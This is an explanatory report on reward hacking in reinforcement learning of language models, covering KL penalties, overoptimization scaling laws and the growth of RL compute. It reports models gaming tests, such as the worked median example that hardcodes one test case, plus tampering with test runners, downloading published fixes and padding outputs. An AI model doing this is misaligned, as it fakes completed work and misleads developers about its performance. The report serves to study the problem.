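# Scaling reinforcement learning and the risk of reward exploitation

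## What does it mean to train a model away from its base model?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after first training the models on text. The score usually comes from an automatic check that only approximates what the developers want, so a model can earn a high score without doing the task as they intended. Most researchers call this reward hacking, which is another name for reward exploitation. How much harm it does depends partly on how far training moves the model from its starting point.

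### The base model and the training loop

That starting point comes mostly from pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that it predicts each next token, a word or a piece of one, a little better. The finished network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate a reply, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the network determines a probability for every possible reply to a prompt.

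A base model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, answers in two sentences and stops.

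After pretraining, a model is usually fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert reserves the term "base model" for the network at the end of pretraining. Here it means the model just before the reinforcement learning stage under discussion, whatever training came earlier, because that is where the stage starts. The model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs that starts out identical to the base model's and then moves away from it.

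A coding task shows how the drift comes about. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a typical one. It consists of a git repository (a folder of code with its history of changes) at a moment when its test suite fails. The environment supplies an operating system and tools for editing and running the code, and a grader runs the tests. Training then repeats four steps:

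1. The policy receives a prompt asking it to fix the bug.
2. It makes many separate attempts, called rollouts. They differ because the software draws tokens at random.
3. The grader runs the tests on each result and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. An algorithm changes the weights so that the choices made in the passing rollouts become more probable and those in the failing rollouts less so.

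The fourth step compares rollouts with one another, so if all of them pass or all fail, the scores don't show which choices were better and the weights get no useful update. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which at least one rollout in 64 or 128 succeeds. Lambert describes this kind of training as taking behaviour that occasionally works in the base model and making it reliable. Training reinforces whichever rollouts pass, without showing the model a correct repair from outside, and on a hard task only a single lucky rollout may pass.

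### Passing the test without fixing the bug

Suppose the repository contains a function for the median, the middle value of a list:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

It works for lists of odd length. For an even length it should average the two middle values, and it doesn't, so the test that expects `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` to equal 2.5 fails: the function returns 3. One rollout produces an honest fix:

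```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

Another produces this:

```python
def median(values):
    if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 2.5
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The second patch passes the test but doesn't fix the bug. Given the list 10, 20, the patched code still returns 20 instead of 15. The grader gives both patches a score of 1, so the weight update treats them as equally good.

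The 1 is the proxy reward, the number that training raises. The verifier, in this case a test suite, assigns it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the proxy reward as r̃ and the quality that developers want, which nobody observes directly, as r\*. Both equal 1 for the honest patch, but for the other patch r̃ is 1 and r\* is close to 0. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the verifier compressing many properties of an output into one number, so that outputs that differ in ways people care about can get the same score.

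Since r\* is unavailable, researchers use a reference score instead, a more trusted measure that they keep out of training. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks from JSON parsers to operating system kernels, measures exploitation as the pass rate on validation tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. If a held-out suite for the median function contained ten lists, five of them of even length and none of them the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the honest patch would pass all ten and the other would pass five or so, for a gap of about 50 points. Where no tests exist, a stronger judge can provide the reference score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the scores from the verifier used in training with those of a reference panel. A reference score can be wrong too. It is useful because it is separate from training, so a developer who starts training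 on it turns it into another proxy.

Anthropic (2025), in the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, defines reward hacking as maximizing reward in a way that satisfies the rules of a task but violates its purpose. Its examples include code that directly outputs the expected values, as the second median patch does. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition from earlier theoretical work, in which hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance under the true objective. A training run can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, a policy that repairs more bugs than its base model but also fakes more repairs shows reward hacking in Anthropic's sense, though it may still be better on average. This report uses the looser definition, which describes conduct and does not imply that the model intends to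 cheat.

Special-casing is one of several shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes others from rollouts on software tasks: searching the web for the exact wording of the bug report, downloading the published fix, and altering the system that runs the tests.

### Learned scores and rule-based scores

The median task belongs to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule or a test checks the answer. To apply the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to the same repository, developers would show reviewers pairs of patches, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, each patch gets a score, and the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers one patch depends on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead means about 73%, and a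 two-point lead about 88%. The reward model then scores every rollout in place of the reviewers.

A reward model learns from a limited set of reviewers' comparisons, and it learns to reward whatever features went along with approval in them. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and pleasing formatting. Lambert adds rare tokens that, through accidents of the reward model's training, raise the score when repeated. A patch with a confident explanation and tidy comments might score well although nobody ran it. The reward model's errors also grow as the policy's outputs become less like those the reviewers compared.

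A response's tone doesn't affect its result on a test suite. The suite is reliable for the cases it runs, but errors outside those cases go undetected. Checking only the final answer to a math problem leaves a similar gap. In an example of Lambert's, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a rule extracts the final number and compares it with 77. A reply that reaches 77 through invented working earns the same reward of 1 as a correct derivation. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports this subtler failure in reasoning tasks, where models exploited unstated assumptions in the verifier's definition of correctness without tampering with anything.

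Many systems mix the two. A grader may be another language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Wang and colleagues point out that the score then inherits that model's blind spots. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, went through a long RLVR stage and then, according to Lambert, a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with learned preference scores.

### Measuring the distance

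Both methods take probability away from some outputs and give it to others. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures the size of the change. In words: draw an output from the policy, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and average over many draws. The formula, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) sets out in a study of RLHF, sums over all outputs y:

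KL(policy ‖ base) = Σ policy(y) · ln( policy(y) / base(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical distributions give zero.

Take a bug so hard that the base model never honestly fixes it. Its rollouts come in two kinds: 90% are honest attempts that leave the test failing, and 10% special-case the test and pass. After some training the policy does each half of the time. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats.

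If the base model had special-cased in only one rollout in a thousand, the same half-and-half policy would be 2.76 nats away, because the measure rises steeply when the policy favours outputs that the base model almost never produced. As Lambert notes, "distance" is a loose word for this measure. Swapping the two distributions in the first example changes the result to 0.37 nats.

Developers can put this quantity into the training objective, and in RLHF they normally do:

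J = E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ base)

E[r] is the average proxy reward, and β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the base model. When β is 1, the half-and-half policy has an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.51, so J is about −0.01. The base model has an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty, so its J is higher, at 0.1. When β is 0.2, the half-and-half policy's penalty falls to 0.10 and its J rises to 0.40, which is higher than the base model's.

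The best policy for a given β has a simple form: multiply each output's base probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For the hard bug this gives:

| β | Share of rollouts that special-case the test | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 2.30 |

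A large β keeps the policy near the base model, and a small β lets it move further toward high-reward outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that as β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those the base model could already produce. The penalty doesn't distinguish between a shift toward honest fixes and a shift toward exploits. If the passing 10% had been honest fixes, the numbers in the table would be the same, and a strong penalty would have held back a real improvement.

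On easier bugs, some rollouts fix the code honestly and others special-case it. Both earn a reward of 1, so under the formula their probabilities grow by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays what it was in the base model. If most of the base model's successes were honest, most of the trained model's would be too. This holds for the ideal optimum, but actual training makes many small, noisy updates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which such updates favour outputs that exploit the verifier over correct ones that earn the same reward.

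### The dispute

A KL penalty keeps a model near its base model, and stopping early or using little compute has a similar effect. All three are forms of weak optimization. For some years such limits contained most of the damage from bad scores, and training past them could bring overoptimization, in which the proxy reward still rises while the reference score falls. Companies now use far more compute for this stage of training. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty as their runs grew longer, in part because rule-based rewards seemed less prone to overoptimization. He considers models robust to overoptimization in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues think this robustness is too readily assumed, since a checkable answer covers only a narrow part of what developers want, and they expect stronger optimization to exploit the rest. Barber and Denain's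 interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether verifiers can improve as fast as training exposes their flaws.

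## Why did staying close to the base model work for so long?

Training a model briefly against an imperfect score usually improves it, but continuing for too long can undo the improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where the decline begins. The idea of a limited KL budget goes back to their study. It holds that a model can move only so far from its base before the proxy reward stops being a useful guide.

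### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Measuring overoptimization takes more judgements of quality than human reviewers can affordably supply. Gao and colleagues replaced the reviewers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and they trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, and the gold model's score served as the reference.

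The base models were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The prompts were general instructions from its InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers varied the size of the proxy (3 million to 3 billion parameters), the number of comparisons it learned from (up to 90,000), the size of the policy (1.2 or 6 billion parameters) and the strength of the KL penalty.

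They also compared two ways of increasing the proxy reward. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the base model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept, without changing the model's weights. This selection makes the output distribution diverge from the base model's by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

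One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n at 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results for single prompts are noisy, and only averages over many prompts gave smooth curves. The pothole's score also suggests that the gold model, itself a reward model, makes errors. Gao and colleagues call the use of a gold model the study's main limitation, since it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

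### The two laws and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away. Gao and colleagues found that the curves became simple when they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

R is the gold score measured from the base model's average, so the base model has R = 0. The constants a and b come from fitting each curve and differ between the two methods.

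Gao and colleagues associate the constant a with random noise in the proxy reward, and b with outputs unlike any the proxy learned from. If the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent random noise, picking high proxy scores means picking partly for noise. This makes the gains smaller than the proxy scores indicate but, under mild assumptions, never reverses them. The second kind of error bends the curve downward. For example, a proxy might have learned from its comparisons that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary lengths but fails for very long ones.

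The laws were fitted to data rather than derived from first principles. Still, the researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning form can't be right for very small distances because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but forms without that defect extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

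The peak of the reinforcement learning law follows from setting its slope to zero:

R′(d) = a − b·ln d − b = 0, so ln d\* = a/b − 1 and d\* = exp(a/b − 1).

Putting d\* back into the law gives the height of the peak:

R(d\*) = d\* · (a − b·(a/b − 1)) = b·d\*.

The gold score returns to the base model's level when ln d = a/b. At that point, d is e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak, and the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

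With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gold score peaks at d\* = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3, a KL of about 106 nats. The score there is 0.3 × 10.3 ≈ 3.1.

| KL from the base model (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.07 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.92 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 200 | 14.1 | 2.90 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | −1.14 |

### Why a short run stays left of the peak

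Other constants would move the numbers in the table but not the shape of the curve. If u is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak, the law reduces to

R / R(d\*) = u · (1 − ln u)

whatever a and b are. A policy halfway to the peak has 85% of the best available gain. At twice the peak distance it has 61%, and at 2.72 times it is back where it started.

In the runs that Gao and colleagues made without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run half as long as the ideal one would therefore lose only about 15% of the gain, while a run three times as long would leave the model worse than its base. For a developer who didn't know the ideal length, stopping too early did less harm than training too long, and small compute budgets meant that developers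 stopped early by default.

In these experiments, the proxy reward kept rising roughly in line with d after the gold score had started to fall, so the decline could not be detected from the proxy reward alone.

A KL budget doesn't carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare amounts of optimization between methods, though it works well within one. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either score, and a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter behaviour a great deal.

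### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked farther from the base model. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Because b appears in an exponent, small changes to it have large effects. In the illustrative case, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL of 106 to about 403 and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

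More comparisons also helped, though the improvement didn't follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for this missing piece. They treat training as a selection problem in which each possible response has a quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about quality only through M pairwise comparisons. Two limits follow. A policy that moves K nats from a base that knows nothing about quality can gain at most σ·√(2K). Comparisons also inform the policy only about the responses they include, and the best of many bell-curve draws improves very slowly with their number, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. The achievable gain therefore grows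 like

√( min(K, ln M) )

up to constants. Once K passes about ln M, moving further brings nothing in this model and risks overoptimization. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, five hundred times as many, adds only about 6 nats to the useful budget.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. This is good evidence that returns to preference data are logarithmic or slower, but it is less decisive about the exact form. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policy, so their budget in nats doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which uses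 KL much less efficiently.

Policy size had little effect on reward exploitation in the study by Gao and colleagues, though they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a better position. But both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

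A developer can also replace the proxy reward model during training. If reviewers compare fresh outputs from the current policy and a new reward model learns from those comparisons, it will have seen outputs like the ones it scores. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if training splits the total distance into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. The gold score gains b·d·ln k, and its peak is k times as far from the base model. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested the formula and expected it to fail for large k.

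They also warned against extrapolating their results to more capable systems. Their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they thought the laws might break down once models could.

### A penalty that works like stopping early

When Gao and colleagues varied the widely used KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, an effect they compared to early stopping. At any given KL, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. They therefore switched the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments, but cautioned that the finding might be sensitive to training settings.

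On this account, a penalty should help where a run would otherwise overshoot and do some harm where it wouldn't. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, against an ordinary reward model with and without a KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare both versions with the same rival model. On harmlessness prompts, the penalty cut losses from 64% to 35% of comparisons and raised wins from 8% to 28%. On helpfulness prompts, it raised losses slightly, from 59% to 64%.

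The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the reviewers' comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to the base model and lowering that of rejected ones. The method rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty so that the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's serves as an implied reward.

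Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They scored the models by how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the ones in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the constraint was loosened. Under loose constraints, the models peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

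The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a curve that rises and then falls but don't clearly favor the logarithmic form. Unlike in the earlier study, model size made a clear difference. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The two findings may be consistent, because the policy doubles as the reward model in these methods, and a larger reward model moved the peak outward in the earlier study.

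### Why reasoning runs dropped the penalty

By 2025, some developers training models to produce long chains of reasoning had begun to see the KL penalty as an obstacle. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning, removes the penalty and gives two reasons.

RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. A model learning long reasoning can end up far from its initial distribution, so the ByteDance and Tsinghua team considered the penalty unnecessary. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved almost none of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After training, it solved about half. Habits such as checking one's own work may be rare in a base model, and the KL penalty is largest when training makes rare behaviour common.

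The second reason is the verifier. The report notes that reward models are prone to exploitation and instead uses a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. The team also rewrote its 17,000 training problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare without error-prone parsing. In terms of the overoptimization law, this approach assumes that b is close to zero for such a rule, in which case the curve has no peak and distance from the base model does no harm.

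The bet is reasonable for the final answer. An integer either matches or it doesn't, however strange the text before it, so the rule has no learned preferences that could fail on unfamiliar outputs. But the rule checks only the final answer, and Wang and colleagues expect stronger optimization to cause harm in what it leaves unchecked.

*DAPO* can't answer this question. Its main measure, accuracy on competition problems, is the same kind of check as its training reward and would miss made-up reasoning steps. *DAPO* also attributes the successive gains in its results table, from 30% to 50%, to five other techniques, and the table has no entry for removing the KL term.

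### Runs that collapse without it

Other teams found that they needed the penalty term. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and video, to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in filmed rooms. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. Training easily collapsed with the penalty coefficient at zero, but not at 0.0001. The team suggests the cause may be specific to this kind of task.

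A coefficient that small can't be keeping the model close to its base in the usual way. A hundred nats of divergence would add a penalty of only 0.01 to the training objective, so the best policy is almost the same with or without the penalty. More likely, the penalty steadies individual updates. It also didn't stop exploitation. Liao and colleagues rewarded answers for using a required format, and some rollouts earned the reward with an empty thinking section. When they added a reward for length, some rollouts contained extra formatting tags as padding. Both rewards were simple rules that didn't use a learned reward model.

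The effect is even larger in a toy setting. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) trained a two-layer network to reverse short sequences of symbols, with a reward only if the whole output was correct. At length seven, GRPO with its KL penalty got 14.5% of sequences wrong. Without the penalty, it got 66.6% wrong at length seven and learned nothing useful at lengths nine and ten.

In this experiment, the reward and the goal are both an exact match, so there is no gap between them to exploit. Without a penalty, the model failed to learn. The collapse that Liao and colleagues saw was also a training failure, since the reward for correct formatting collapsed too. Both results show that a KL term can be needed for stability, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents reward exploitation.

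### A reference that moves with the policy

A developer can keep training stable by limiting how far the policy moves from a recent copy of itself, rather than from the base model. PPO has always done a version of this by discouraging large departures from the policy that produced the current batch of rollouts. *DAPO* does the same without a KL term. For each token, its objective stops rewarding increases in probability beyond 28% above the rollout-time value, or decreases beyond 20% below it.

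Kaddour's method makes the moving reference explicit. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts and the verifier scores them. The algorithm multiplies each rollout's current probability by e raised to its standardized score to get target probabilities for the group, then adjusts the weights toward them. This target is the exact optimum of a familiar objective, average score minus a KL penalty, except that the penalty measures distance from the copy of the policy that generated the rollouts. At sequence length ten, the full method made errors on 7.4% of sequences, while the version without this anchor to the earlier policy failed on more than 99%.

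After each round, however, the reference moves to wherever the policy has got to. Take the bug that the base model never honestly fixes, where 10% of its rollouts pass by special-casing the test. Suppose that training repeatedly applies the optimum for β = 1, with the plain reward of 1 or 0, and replaces the reference after every round:

| Round | Share of rollouts that special-case the test | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
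|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Five rounds turn an occasional exploit into the normal behaviour, although no single round moves the policy by more than 0.12 nats. They produce exactly the same policy as a single optimization with a fixed reference and β = 0.2. In general, T rounds against a moving reference are equivalent to one run against the base model with the penalty divided by T. Extra compute therefore keeps weakening the effective penalty for moving away from the base model when the reference moves, whereas with a fixed reference it brings the policy closer to a set end point.

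A moving reference slows the drift. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's built-in limit made the policy diverge from the base model much more slowly. The limit also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that divergence, though they didn't know why.

### Knowing when to stop

If a KL penalty behaves like early stopping, a developer who drops the penalty can stop training early instead. This requires a reference score, measured at regular checkpoints, that starts to fall when real quality does. The experiments with a gold model included such a score by design, but in ordinary training, measuring it usually takes more resources than measuring the proxy.

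Signals that are easier to measure don't replace direct measurement of quality. The proxy reward keeps rising after quality peaks. KL divergence from the base model locates the peak only if someone has already measured how quality changes with KL for that verifier and training method. In DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was strongly related to summary quality.

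The reference score doesn't need to be very precise, because the curve is flat near its top. Under the reinforcement learning law, a policy that stops at half or double the ideal KL loses less than 8% of the best gain. Choosing among a few dozen checkpoints also puts little optimization pressure on the reference score, far less than training on it would.

The reference measure has to be able to detect the failure in question. Scores on a benchmark that compares final answers will keep rising while the reasoning gets worse, and a hidden test suite that misses a shortcut will miss it at every checkpoint. Experiments from 2026 again found a peak followed by a decline, but this pattern was visible only because the experiments included a second measure. A developer without one may notice the problem only in the finished model and have to roll the run back.

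### Measuring distance inside the reward model

Several researchers have looked for a restraint that targets exploitation more directly than KL, which also penalizes harmless changes of wording. Instead of KL, Miao and colleagues propose measuring distance between the reward model's internal features that predict what reviewers prefer.

They first change how the reward model learns. It has to squeeze each response into a compact list of numbers, its latent representation, under an objective that favours information about which response reviewers preferred and penalizes everything else about the text. Next they run responses from the base model through it and record the centre and spread of the resulting cloud. For each new rollout s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance from that cloud,

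D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where μ is the centre and Σ the covariance. This is ordinary distance rescaled by the cloud's spread, so that a deviation in a direction where base responses hardly vary counts for more than the same deviation where they vary a lot. The training objective becomes the proxy reward minus γ·D(s), with γ setting the strength of the penalty.

The evidence for it comes from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 flagged some responses as exploitative because they were overcautious, off the point or padded. Those responses lay far outside the cloud, while the trained model's normal responses stayed within it. On Llama2-7B, the new penalty beat a KL penalty on helpfulness prompts, winning 57% of comparisons, losing 13% and tying the rest. On harmlessness prompts it won more narrowly, 30% to 24%.

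Miao and colleagues use the same measurement to count the share of responses so far out that a response from the base model's cloud would have less than a 1% chance of landing there. In runs against an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and they suggest using the rise as a signal to stop training. That would be valuable because it needs no reference score once the cloud is in place.

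The evidence has three weaknesses. GPT-4 both flagged the exploitative responses and judged the win rates, so any blind spot it has affects both. A low alarm count in runs that use the penalty is partly guaranteed, because those runs train the policy to keep the distance small. The pattern also appeared only in the compressed reward model, and outliers in an ordinary one didn't reliably mark exploitation.

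All these tests also concern RLHF. A run that uses a test suite or an answer key has no reward model to take a latent representation from, so developers would have to train one. DAPO's first objection would then apply again, because a model that learns to reason at length should produce responses unlike its base model's, and nobody has shown that this measure can distinguish such progress from a new exploit.

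## How much more compute now goes into reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning runs used to end before the policy had moved far from its base model, because their compute budgets were small. Those budgets started to grow quickly after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. Companies disclose little about the size of this growth, so outsiders have had to estimate it from charts without numbers and a few technical reports.

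### What outsiders knew in 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI collected the available evidence, including a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, o1's successor, that plotted AIME scores against training compute. The final version of o3 used ten times the compute of o1, which had come out four months earlier. OpenAI's presenters didn't say what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch took it to be reinforcement learning compute alone, because the chart included an early version of o1 that scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total compute, pretraining included, would solve hardly any AIME problems.

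The chart showed a ratio but no absolute amount. To find one, Epoch looked at DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks. Epoch estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform), about 20% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3, R1's base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both models did well on benchmarks, but Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other companies' models, so the small amounts of compute they used are weak evidence of how much o1 and o3 needed.

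### Two figures for DeepSeek's run

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower share for DeepSeek, 3.75% of pretraining compute. That figure covers R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained model, and most of Epoch's figure does too.

Epoch AI made its estimate in January 2025, when DeepSeek had published the number of training steps but not the cost of the run. It multiplied the steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the average length of an answer:

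8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Each token passes through 37 billion active parameters, at about 8 operations per parameter, which gives a total of roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for all tokens. The figures of 1,024 questions and 64 answers came from an earlier DeepSeek project, and Epoch called them the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

Later that year, the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) disclosed the actual usage in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. That is about 3.8% of the compute used to pretrain V3, which was about 2.66 million GPU-hours by Epoch's count. Including the further training that turned R1-Zero's results into R1, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining compute, which would cost $294,000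 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Epoch's estimate is in operations and the disclosed figure is in GPU-hours, but converting the hours to operations doesn't close the gap. Epoch assumed that an H800 performs at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the disclosed 101,000 GPU-hours amount to 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which is still less than Epoch's estimate. V3's pretraining ran at about 23% of peak speed, and at that rate the hours come to about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the estimate. The gap is probably due to batch size. Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per step for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek used 512 when it trained a smaller model of 32 billion parameters in the same way.

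Reinforcement learning's share of compute will usually differ somewhat depending on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP, because generating rollouts leaves chips idle more often than pretraining does. In a later comparison of research and training costs, Epoch AI assumed that chips run at 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. A company that used equal GPU-hours for both would therefore probably perform fewer operations in reinforcement learning.

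### Catching up with pretraining

Epoch expected reinforcement learning compute to grow tenfold every few months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, which at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch thought this might happen within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. The correction to the R1 figure hardly changes the forecast, because starting from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²³ adds less than one tenfold step, or a few months at most.

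Growth has to slow because of how the costs add up. While the stage is tiny, multiplying it by ten barely changes the cost of a model. Once it equals pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the whole training budget by 5.5, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). With pretraining fixed at 1 unit, the steps look like this:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
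|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

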